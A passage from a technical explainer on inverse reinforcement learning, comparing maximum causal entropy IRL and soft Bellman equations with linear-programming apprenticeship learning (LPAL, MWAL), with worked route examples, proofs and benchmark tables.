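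Gleave and Toyer give a milder example, simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A sure path reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches the same goal in one step half the time, and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Because the shortcut succeeds with probability one half, the value of the successful shortcut is lowered by ln 2, or 0.69, from 1 to 0.31. Without discounting, the agent prefers the sure path but still takes the shortcut one time in three, even though the shortcut's expected value is −49.5. If the discount factor is below 0.31, the extra step lowers the sure path's value below 0.31, and the agent prefers the shortcut.

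### The effect on the learned reward

The same error distorts any reward fitted with this formula. Suppose a demonstrator takes the first shortcut once in a hundred trips. If the sure route is worth 5 and success is worth 10, the approximation gives the shortcut a probability of about 0.94 or more, however large the penalty for crashing. To match the demonstrations, the learner has to lower the reward for success to 2.7 or less. The fitted reward then suggests that the demonstrator cares little about success, when the real reason for their caution may be a fear of crashing.

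*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called the 2008 argument for random transitions heuristic and supplied a rigorous one. Among all path distributions with the demonstrated feature counts, the formula gives the one closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution defined by the transition probabilities alone. However, there may be no policy that can produce the resulting distribution.

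Fitting this model exactly can also give strange rewards. Suppose success and crash each have their own feature, and the demonstrations contain nine crashes for every success, matching the true odds. The fitted model must give success and crash the same reward, because any difference would shift its odds away from 9:1. The demonstrator therefore appears indifferent between arriving and crashing, no matter how rarely they took the shortcut.

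When transitions are random, the 2008 algorithm can compute the wrong expected feature counts for its model. Its backward pass uses the optimistic weights, but its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. For the rewards above, the forward pass gives 0.09 successes and 0.84 crashes per trip, while the path distribution gives 0.94 successes and almost no crashes.

### Causal entropy

The 2010 paper replaced the entropy of paths with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts:

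H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the sure route and the shortcut. The causal entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. The ordinary conditional entropy of the action given all the states is zero, because the final state reveals which route the agent took. The entropy of the whole path is 0.86, because it also includes the uncertainty about whether the shortcut will succeed.

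Gleave and Toyer write this last relationship as an identity, in which the entropy of the whole path equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising whole-path entropy would therefore favour actions with unpredictable outcomes. With no reward at all, an agent that maximised whole-path entropy would take the shortcut 58 per cent of the time, while one that maximised causal entropy would take each route half the time. This bias is much smaller than the error in the 2008 approximation. The shortcut's unpredictability is equivalent to only 0.33 units of reward, far too little to offset an expected value of −89.

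### The soft Bellman equations

The new problem is to maximise causal entropy while matching the demonstrated feature counts, with the transition probabilities held at their true values. As before, the multipliers θ act as reward weights. For a fixed θ, the agent maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, and working backwards from the last step gives the solution.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, including everything that follows. At each state the agent chooses probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ π(a|s)[Q(s, a) − ln π(a|s)]. The best choice is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the maximum is ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). This gives the soft Bellman equations:

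Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Soft value iteration applies the first two equations repeatedly. If the process has a fixed number of steps, the policy may depend on the step. If the process runs forever with γ below 1, the iteration converges to a unique solution and the policy is stationary.

The 2008 approximation, written in the same form without discounting, is Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s) + ln E[exp(V(s′))]. It averages the exponentials of the next states' values, so a single very good outcome can dominate the average. The soft Bellman equations average the values themselves. In the shortcut example, the soft Bellman equations give Q = 5 for the sure route and Q = −89 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut with probability exp(−94), or about 10⁻⁴¹. The table repeats both calculations with milder outcomes in place of the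 crash.

| Reward if the shortcut fails | Expected value of the shortcut | Probability of taking it, 2008 approximation | Probability of taking it, soft Bellman equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| −10 | −8 | 0.94 | 0.000002 |
| −100 | −89 | 0.94 | 10⁻⁴¹ |

By Jensen's inequality, ln E[exp(V)] is never less than E[V], so the approximation can only overstate the value of an uncertain action. The size of the error depends on the scale of the rewards. If all three rewards in the original example are divided by 100, the approximation gives the shortcut a probability of 30 per cent, and the soft Bellman equations give it 28 per cent. The assumption that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour is reasonable in that case, because the rewards are so small that the agent acts almost at random anyway.

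The algorithm learns the weights as before, except that the forward pass now gives the correct expected counts because the policy and the model use the same transition probabilities.

Economists derive these equations without using entropy, by adding random shocks to rewards, as recursive logit does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, a person who always picks the best action appears to follow the soft policy to an observer who can't see the shocks. The entropy term then equals the expected value of the shocks, so the model doesn't have to assume that people like to randomise.

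### Why the two versions agree when moves always succeed

If each action leads to a single next state, E[V(s′)] and ln E[exp(V(s′))] are both equal to V(s′), so the two recursions are identical. Without discounting, the probability of a path under the soft policy is

Π π(aₜ|sₜ) = exp(Σ [θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / exp(V(s₀)).

The intermediate values cancel, which leaves the 2008 formula with exp(V(s₀)) as its partition function. Both versions therefore give the same fitted weights in the two-route example and the same results for Pittsburgh, where Ziebart and colleagues treated the road network as deterministic.

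With discounting, the values no longer cancel in this way. Gleave and Toyer restore the match by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, but the result is not a normalised probability distribution.

### The worst-case prediction guarantee

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also extended the forecasting game that justifies maximum entropy to random transitions. The forecaster now predicts each action from only the states and actions so far, and incurs the −ln p penalty each time. They proved that the policy with maximum causal entropy minimises the worst-case expected total penalty, or log-loss. They note that maximising conditional or whole-path entropy and then averaging over future states does not have this property.

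The theorem follows from the undiscounted soft Bellman equations. The forecaster's penalty at each step is V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ). When the penalties are summed along a path, the later values cancel in expectation, so the expected total is V(s₀) − θ·f̃ for every demonstrator with counts f̃. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing one of these demonstrators over another. No other forecast has a better worst case, because the adversary could choose the maximum-causal-entropy policy. The lowest possible expected penalty against that policy is its causal entropy, which also equals V(s₀) − θ·f̃.

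The cancellation requires the transition probabilities to be known and correct. The solution has the soft Bellman form if some policy can achieve the demonstrated counts and the solution gives every action a positive probability. Counts from a small sample can easily be ones that no policy can achieve. If a demonstrator takes the shortcut five times, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five trips end in a crash. No policy can match those counts, because any policy that takes the shortcut produces, on average, one successful trip for every nine crashes. A learner can avoid this by counting how often the demonstrator chose the shortcut and calculating the expected outcomes from the known probabilities, or by requiring the counts to match only within a tolerance.

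### Tests on simulated agents and a helicopter

The 2010 paper compared its causal model with the older way of handling random transitions in a pursuit game. Three agents moved on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent liked or disliked sharing a cell with each of the others. The researchers simulated six games, trained both models on five 40-step sequences from each game, and tested them on a sixth sequence. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The simulated agents had planned with the true transition probabilities, as the causal model assumes, so the result does not show how well it would predict people who misjudge those probabilities.

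Another experiment involved learning to hover a simulated helicopter under random disturbances. The demonstrations were five trajectories of 100 steps each, recorded from the optimal controller for a known cost function with noise added to its actions. Maximum causal entropy and maximum margin planning were each used to learn a cost function from these imperfect demonstrations, and the optimal controller for each learned cost function was evaluated under the true one. The controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly, because no cost function makes behaviour with the demonstrated features optimal. The controller from maximum causal entropy performed better than the demonstrations.

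Much of this success comes from the cost being a quadratic function of the state and action. With such a cost, matching the average squares and products of these variables is enough to match the demonstrator's expected cost. Because the simulator's dynamics were also linear, with Gaussian noise, the soft policy takes the optimal controller for the learned cost and adds random noise to its actions. Removing that noise leaves the average action in each state unchanged and makes the helicopter deviate less, which cannot increase a quadratic cost that penalises deviations. The optimal controller is therefore at least as good as the demonstrator, even if the learned cost function is wrong.

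Other problems have no such guarantee. In the two-route example, the optimal policy for the fitted weights always goes through white. If the true reward were 1 for the red route and 0 for the white one, the demonstrator and the soft policy would both earn 0.1 per trip on average, but that optimal policy would earn nothing. The helicopter experiment also did not include a comparison with the 2008 approximation, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from causal entropy.

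### What "maximum-entropy IRL" means today

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called the causal version the most popular formulation, and recent papers often use it but leave "causal" out of the name. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) maximises causal entropy, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) defines "MaxEnt-IRL" using the soft policy. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise fits a stochastic policy using the likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

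The path version is also still in use. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues presents it with a separate expression for random transitions, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits the 2008 method with handling randomness in the environment. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) combines the two versions. It assumes the demonstrator follows the soft policy but writes the probability of a path as its transition probabilities times its exponentiated reward. In general, that formula is correct for the soft policy only if moves are deterministic.

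Software also differs in which version it uses. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that the implementations available online largely followed the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision. Guided cost learning, a later method that estimates the partition function from sampled paths, uses the path version and assumes deterministic moves. By contrast, Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, which solves the soft Bellman equations from sampled transitions, as prevalent in inverse reinforcement learning. If a program has an explicit transition model, its backward pass shows which version it uses. The causal version averages the values of the next states, while the 2008 approximation averages their exponentials.

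## How does linear-programming apprenticeship learning find a policy without estimating the reward?

LPAL looks for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in a given class, so it does not need to identify which of those rewards is the true one. It finds the policy by solving a single linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The programme solves a game that Syed and Schapire set up earlier.

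### The game against an adversary

In the game of Syed and Schapire, the learner chooses a policy π and an imaginary adversary chooses the reward weights w, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. The learner's payoff is its own return minus the demonstrator's,

w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E)),

and the adversary tries to make this as small as possible. The value of the game is the best payoff that the learner can guarantee:

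v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E)).

This is a maximin objective, since the learner picks the policy whose worst result over the possible rewards is best. Call μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E) the policy's gap in feature i. The payoff is a weighted average of the gaps, so it can't be lower than the smallest gap, and the adversary reaches the smallest gap by putting all the weight on that feature. Therefore

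v* = max over π of min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)].

The true weights are among the adversary's options, so a policy that attains v* earns at least v* more than the demonstrator.

If the learner and the demonstrator face the same start distribution, v* is never negative, because the learner could adopt the demonstrator's policy and make every gap zero. Syed and Schapire need a longer argument, because they allow the learner only mixtures of deterministic policies, while the demonstrator may randomise at every step. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the adversary chooses the weights first. Some deterministic policy is then optimal for those weights, so the demonstrator can't beat it. Neither argument works when the learner starts somewhere else. If each white cell carries a penalty of 1, and the learner's only way out crosses five of them while the demonstrator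 crossed three, v* is −2.

The value v* is positive when some policy does better than the demonstrator on every feature. Suppose white and red cells each have a basis reward of −1, and the two-route example has a third route through five white cells and one red cell. A demonstrator who always takes this detour has counts of (−5, −1). The white route has counts of (−3, 0), which are higher by 2 and 1. No policy can have a red count above 0, so v* is 1, and the learner's return exceeds the demonstrator's by at least 1 under any permitted weights. A positive v* means that the demonstrator is not optimal for any reward in the class.

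This improvement depends on knowing the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, a thesis with fuller proofs of these results, Syed (2010) suggests including both a feature and its negative when the sign is unknown. A policy that gains on one then loses equally on the other, and since v* is at least 0, an optimal policy must have a gap of zero in both. The learner therefore has to match the demonstrator's count of that feature exactly.

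The units of the features also affect which policy the learner chooses. In the detour example, the learner never crosses red. If the basis reward for red changes from −1 to −10, its best policy takes the direct red route on about 62 per cent of trips. The learner's advantage on red now measures ten times as large, so it gives up part of that advantage to cross fewer white cells, where the gap is now smallest. Syed considers a stricter rule, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Some changes of units don't affect that rule, but this one does because it changes the order of the gaps.

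The game can be solved without a demonstrator by setting μ(π_E) to zero, which gives the policy with the best worst-case return. In the original two-route example, with −1 for each cell of either colour, that policy goes through white a quarter of the time and has an expected return of −0.75 under the worst weights. The demonstrations therefore set the baseline for the learner's performance on each feature, and different baselines can lead to very different policies.

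### Playing the game in rounds: MWAL

The textbook way to solve such a game is to write out a table of payoffs, with one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy. That is hopeless here, because a grid of 16 by 16 cells with four actions already has 4²⁵⁶ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Syed and Schapire used a multiplicative-weights method instead, which never writes out the table. They named the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It starts with equal weights on all features and repeats three steps:

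1. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
2. Compute that policy's feature counts and its gap in each feature.
3. Multiply each weight by β raised to the power of the gap, with β slightly below 1, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

MWAL gives more weight to features in which the policy did badly, so those features count more when it computes later policies. After T rounds, it returns a mixed policy that follows one of the T policies, each chosen with equal probability.

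In the two-route example, again with basis rewards of −1, equal weights give the white route a total reward of −1.5 and the red route −0.5, so the first policy takes the red route. Its gaps from the demonstrator's counts of (−2.7, −0.1) are 2.7 for white and −0.9 for red, so weight moves from white to red. Once red has more than three times the weight of white, the white route becomes optimal. The white policy's gaps are −0.3 and 0.1, so the weights move back more slowly. These movements cancel only if the white policy appears in nine rounds out of ten, so the final mixture approaches the demonstrator's proportions.

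*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that the method works. In each round the learner plays the best response to the current weights, so its payoff in that round is at least v*. The multiplicative update ensures that the adversary does almost as well on average as it would have with the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The mixed policy's payoff against its worst weights is therefore at least v* minus an error that shrinks like √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ).

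Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, while the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows with k ln k. For 22 features between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a total permitted error of 3, Syed and Schapire's bound is about 1,400 rounds, each of which requires solving a complete planning problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) object to this general approach because it reduces the easier problem of imitation to repeatedly solving the harder problem of reinforcement learning.

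The mixed policy is also awkward to use. It picks one of its component policies at random at the start, and its guarantee holds only on average over that choice. The components may behave very differently. At least one must do as well as the mixture under the true reward, but the learner can't tell which without knowing that reward.

### Flow constraints and occupancy measures

LPAL avoids both the rounds and the lottery by choosing an occupancy measure x(s, a) directly instead of a policy. Write p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′, a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The Bellman flow constraints are

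Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′) for every state s, and x(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the second sum runs over all s′ and a′. The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side adds up the starts there and the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These constraints are much older than apprenticeship learning. *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (2024) traces the linear-programming approach to MDPs to several papers from the 1960s.

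Syed and colleagues prove that every x satisfying the constraints is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. To see why, multiply both sides of this definition by the denominator and replace it with the right side of the flow constraint:

x(s, a) = π(a|s) [p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s|s′, a′)].

The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equation, because the expected visits to s with action a equal the expected visits to s times the probability that π chooses a there. If two vectors satisfy the equation, their difference d satisfies it without the p₀ term. Summing absolute values then gives Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|, since the probabilities of next states and of actions each add up to 1. Because γ is below 1, d must be zero. The equation therefore has only one solution, so x is the occupancy measure of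 π.

The policy is unique except in states it never reaches. In those states the ratio is 0/0, and *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action leaves the occupancy measure unchanged. The proof also needs discounting, because with γ equal to 1 the constraints would allow a flow that circulates forever around a loop the agent never enters. The two-route example has no loops, so the theorem holds there without discounting.

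The same theorem makes it possible to convert a mixed policy into a stationary one. The average of several occupancy measures still satisfies the linear constraints, so it is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The conversion must average occupancies, not action probabilities. Suppose a mixed policy chooses between two policies with equal probability. The first passes a junction nine times and always turns left, while the second passes it once and turns right. The equivalent stationary policy turns left with probability 0.9, because nine of every ten visits to the junction come from the first policy. Syed and colleagues used this conversion in MWAL-Dual, a variant that runs the same rounds as MWAL but returns a stationary policy.

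### The linear programme and its guarantee

A policy's feature counts are linear in its occupancy measure, since μᵢ = Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a). The only non-linear part of the maximin objective is the minimum over features. LPAL replaces that minimum with a new variable B that may not exceed any of the gaps. With μ̂ᵢ for the demonstrator's estimated count of feature i, the programme is:

maximise B over B and x, subject to

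- B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂ᵢ for every feature i
- the Bellman flow constraints on x.

At the optimum, B equals the smallest gap, because otherwise the solver could increase B. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. The programme has |S||A| + 1 variables and |S| + k constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 256 by 256 cells with four actions and 64 features, that makes 262,145 variables and 65,600 constraints. This is large but manageable, unlike the table with one column per policy.

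The guarantee follows in three steps if every estimated count is within ε of the true count and the learner's policy π_L comes from an optimal solution (B*, x*).

Some policy attains the value v* against the true counts, and each of its gaps against the estimated counts is at least v* − ε. Its occupancy measure and B = v* − ε therefore form a feasible point of the programme, so B* ≥ v* − ε.

Second, the programme's constraints say that μᵢ(π_L) ≥ μ̂ᵢ + B* for every feature. Since μ̂ᵢ is at least μᵢ(π_E) − ε,

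μᵢ(π_L) ≥ μᵢ(π_E) + v* − 2ε.

Third, multiply each of these inequalities by the true weight of its feature and add them up. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so

V(π_L) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε,

where V is the return under the true reward. This is the result that Syed and colleagues state as V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − O(ε). If the solver stops short of the optimum, its tolerance comes off the right side as well.

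The proof requires the true reward to lie in the class, with every sign correct, but the demonstrator does not have to be optimal or even sensible.

### Solving the two-route example

Take the agent at A, with a basis reward of −1 per white cell and −1 per red cell. The demonstrator's counts are (−2.7, −0.1). If the learner goes through white with probability p, the flow constraints give each white cell an occupancy of p and the red cell 1 − p. The gaps are

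- white: −3p + 2.7
- red: −(1 − p) + 0.1 = p − 0.9.

Raising p lowers the first gap and raises the second. Both are zero at p = 0.9, and any other p makes one of them negative. At p = 1, for example, the learner never crosses red, but its white gap is −0.3, so it would do worse than the demonstrator if only white cells mattered. LPAL therefore returns p = 0.9 with v* = 0. It crosses red once in ten trips, as the demonstrator did, whether or not the demonstrator's crossings were mistakes.

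The result changes if the designer gives the features different signs. The table keeps the same ten demonstrations and changes only the basis rewards.

| Basis reward per white cell | Basis reward per red cell | Learner's probability of white | v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second row, the designer declares white good and red bad, so more white journeys improve both features and the learner stops crossing red. In the third row, the learner always crosses red, although the demonstrator avoided it nine times in ten. This behavior is correct if the designer chose the right signs. But if red is a hazard with reward −1 and white cells have reward 0, the learner's reward per trip is 0.9 lower than the demonstrator's, and the guarantee does not apply because the true reward lies outside the assumed class.

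### What the dual variables mean

Although LPAL returns no reward, solving it also produces a set of weights. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint of the first. When the first has a finite optimum, both have the same optimal value. For ordinary planning, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a pair of this kind, in which one programme searches over value functions and the other over occupancy measures. LPAL adds a constraint for each feature to the occupancy programme, so its dual has a weight wᵢ for each feature as well as a value V(s) for each state:

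minimise Σ p₀(s) V(s) − w·μ̂, subject to

- V(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a
- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature, and Σ wᵢ = 1.

For fixed w, the first line of constraints keeps Σ p₀(s) V(s) at or above the best possible return under the reward w·φ, and the minimisation brings it down to that return. Solving the dual therefore gives the weights under which an optimal agent would beat the demonstrator by the least, which are the adversary's best weights in the game.

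In the two-route example, the adversary's weights are 0.25 for white and 0.75 for red. A red cell then carries the same penalty as three white ones, both routes have a total penalty of 0.75, and the learner can't gain by changing how often it takes each route. With any other weights, one route would be better, and a learner that always took the better route would beat a demonstrator who sometimes took the worse one.

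These weights would be the same whether the demonstrator took the red route on 1 per cent of trips or 99 per cent, so they are not an estimate of what the demonstrator wanted. MaxEnt IRL fits a difference of about 4.6 in both cases, in favour of white in the first and red in the second. If the demonstrator never takes red, the adversary's weights are not unique, because any weights that make the penalty for red at least three times that for white give the same value.

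Zahavy and colleagues nevertheless call the adversary's side of the game inverse reinforcement learning and the learner's side apprenticeship learning. This is reasonable in a limited sense, because when v* is zero and the counts are exact, the demonstrator is optimal under the adversary's weights, which are therefore one of the many rewards that could explain the behaviour. When v* is positive, the demonstrator falls short of optimal by v* even under the most favourable weights.

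### When the signs of the weights are unknown

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, wanted to compare LPAL with methods that learn from the demonstrations which features are good. They therefore let the weights take either sign and required only that their absolute values add up to at most 1. For a vector of gaps d, the adversary now puts all the weight on the largest gap in absolute terms and chooses the sign that hurts the learner:

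min over w of w·d = −max over i of |dᵢ|.

The learner's problem becomes minimising the largest gap in any feature count, in either direction. It is still a linear programme:

minimise B over B and x, subject to

- B ≥ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂ᵢ for every feature i
- B ≥ μ̂ᵢ − Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) for every feature i
- the Bellman flow constraints on x.

Whenever some policy can reproduce the demonstrator's estimated counts, the optimal B is zero and the learner matches those counts exactly. This variant can never guarantee an improvement, because an adversary who chooses the sign can turn any difference from the demonstrator into a loss. In the two-route example, it gives p = 0.9 for all four rows of the sign table.

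The shape of the permitted set of weights determines how the learner measures its gaps. If the sum of the absolute weights is limited, the learner minimises the largest gap. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, instead let each weight lie between −1 and 1, so the learner minimises the sum of the absolute gaps. If the length of the weight vector is limited, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, the learner minimises the straight-line distance. All three have the same solutions when exact matching is possible, but they can differ when it is not, for instance because a small sample gives counts that no policy can match.

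Brown and colleagues also criticise the worst-case reward because the adversary may choose one that contradicts the demonstrations. In the two-route example, the learner can't give up the red route in the first row of the sign table because the adversary could respond by putting all the weight on white. Under that reward the best policy always goes through red, and a demonstrator who took white nine times in ten would have been acting very badly. A method that assumed the demonstrator was roughly competent could treat this reward as unlikely, but LPAL makes no such assumption, so it has to guard against it.

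### Running times on grids

Syed and colleagues compared the algorithms on square grids like Abbeel and Ng's, with one feature per region. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of sending it to a random cell. In each trial, they drew random weights for the regions, most of them zero, and gave every algorithm the exact feature counts of the optimal policy. They timed how long each algorithm took to find a policy with at least 95 per cent of the value of the demonstrator's. The table gives average times in seconds over ten trials on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer. MWAL appears twice because its planning step can use either value iteration or policy iteration, another standard planning algorithm.

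| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 90.2 | 1.6 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 130 | 75.8 | 121 | 1.9 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 247 | 2.8 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 441 | 267 | 361 | 4.8 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11.1 |
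| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114 | 85.3 | 3,652 | 30.5 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

LPAL was fastest in every case, but the size of its lead depended mostly on the number of features. With 64 regions, it was between 2.5 and 7 times as fast as the best version of MWAL, and the lead was smallest on the largest grid. With one region per cell on the 48 by 48 grid, it was about 100 times as fast as the nearest alternative. MWAL recomputes every feature count in each round, while an extra feature adds only one constraint to LPAL. On that grid, LPAL's time fell from 16.9 to 11.1 seconds as the number of regions grew from 256 to 2,304. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may make the programme easier to solve.

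MWAL-Dual took more than eight hours on the largest grid, probably because it calls the linear-programming solver in every round. The general bound on such solvers' running time grows with the problem size to the power 3.5, so it increases 128-fold when the number of cells quadruples. LPAL's time grew only about sevenfold between the two largest grids.

These figures measure only computation, since the algorithms received exact counts and an optimal demonstrator. But MWAL learned better policies than LPAL in a driving simulator where the demonstrators were far from optimal.

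### Larger problems

The programme needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be solved directly when there are millions of states or when positions are continuous. Kamoutsi and colleagues reduce the number of variables by writing the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of a few chosen vectors and searching only over the weights. Such a sum may break the flow constraints, so they add to the objective a penalty for each violation. At each step, their algorithm estimates the direction of improvement from one random state and one random state-action pair. To obtain a policy, they set any negative entries in the sum to zero and normalise as before.

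The number of steps provably depends on the number of chosen vectors and not on the number of states. However, the result is only guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best combination of those vectors. If every combination is far from the demonstrator's behaviour, more computation doesn't help. The bound also depends on sampling states and actions in suitable proportions.

Zahavy and colleagues sped up the iterative search. They showed that a slightly modified version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a convex function without leaving the permitted set. They then added steps that remove weight from unhelpful policies that entered the mixture early. With these steps, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the bound for MWAL grows with 1/ε², so reducing the error tenfold makes MWAL's bound a hundred times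 larger.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the occupancy approach to match the whole distribution of the demonstrator's returns instead of only their average. The method adds the reward accumulated so far to the state, finds an occupancy measure by linear programming, and normalises it into a policy as Syed and colleagues did. This policy can reproduce a demonstrator's caution about uncertain outcomes, which the average return does not reveal.

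The most widely scaled methods that grew out of LPAL don't use a linear programme. According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, LPAL's formulation inspired two 2016 methods, one of them generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Both adjust a policy's parameters by gradient steps, need no transition model, and work in large and continuous environments. But the problem is convex in the occupancy measure and generally not in the policy's parameters, so a gradient method may converge to a poor policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues point out that these methods offer no guarantee of the resulting policy's quality.

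## How are the two methods related, and why do both return random policies?

MaxEnt IRL and LPAL both look for an occupancy measure that satisfies the Bellman flow constraints and compares well with the demonstrator's, but they make the comparison differently, and only MaxEnt IRL adds a bonus for randomness. In the two-route example with a penalty on both colours, both methods return a policy that takes the white route with probability 0.9. LPAL randomises there because no deterministic policy balances the two feature counts. MaxEnt IRL randomises for the same reason, and also because its bonus favours random behaviour wherever the counts allow it.

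### One problem over occupancy measures

LPAL's linear programme chooses an occupancy measure x(s, a) directly. MaxEnt IRL can do the same, because the occupancy measure determines the policy and therefore its causal entropy:

H(x) = −Σ x(s, a) ln [x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′)],

where the inner sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. The causal version of MaxEnt IRL is then

maximise H(x) subject to Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) = μ̂ᵢ for every feature i, and the Bellman flow constraints on x.

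Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that H is strictly concave in x, so this problem has only one solution. LPAL's objective is not strictly concave, and many occupancy measures may be optimal. The same approach works without discounting, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, which writes causal entropy as a function of long-run visit frequencies.

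Ho and Ermon also gave a general problem that contains both methods. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, the problem is

maximise H(x) − D(x), where D(x) = max over r of [Σ r(s, a)(x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)) − ψ(r)].

Here x_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and ψ is a penalty the analyst places on reward functions r. The sum inside the brackets is the demonstrator's return minus the learner's, so D(x) is large when the demonstrator does much better than the learner under some reward with a low penalty. Ho and Ermon proved that the solution is the policy obtained by first fitting a reward with causal entropy and penalty ψ, then maximising that reward plus entropy. The table shows how the choice of ψ produces each method.

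| Rewards that ψ allows | Resulting D(x) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward, with no penalty | 0 if x = x_E, otherwise infinite | Exact occupancy matching |
| w·φ with any weights | 0 if the feature counts match, otherwise infinite | MaxEnt IRL |
| w·φ with w of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between the counts | Abbeel and Ng's matching, plus entropy |
| w·φ with non-negative weights that add up to 1 | Minus the smallest gap | LPAL, plus entropy |
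| Any positive reward, with a penalty that depends on the demonstrations | Jensen–Shannon divergence between x and x_E, up to a constant | GAIL |

In the MaxEnt row, if any feature count doesn't match, the maximisation over r can put unlimited weight on that feature, so D(x) is infinite. The penalty therefore acts as a constraint that the counts must match. The first row shows why features are useful. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a finite sample leaves most entries of x_E at zero, so exact occupancy matching would forbid every state-action pair missing from the data.

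To remove the entropy bonus from the LPAL row, the weights are allowed to add up to α instead of 1, which multiplies D(x) by α. As α grows, the entropy matters less and the solution approaches LPAL's. The next table shows the probability of the white route for the ten demonstrations in the two-route example, under two of the sign choices considered earlier.

| Total weight α | White and red both bad | White good, red bad |
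|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99995 |
| LPAL, no entropy bonus | 0.90 | 1 |

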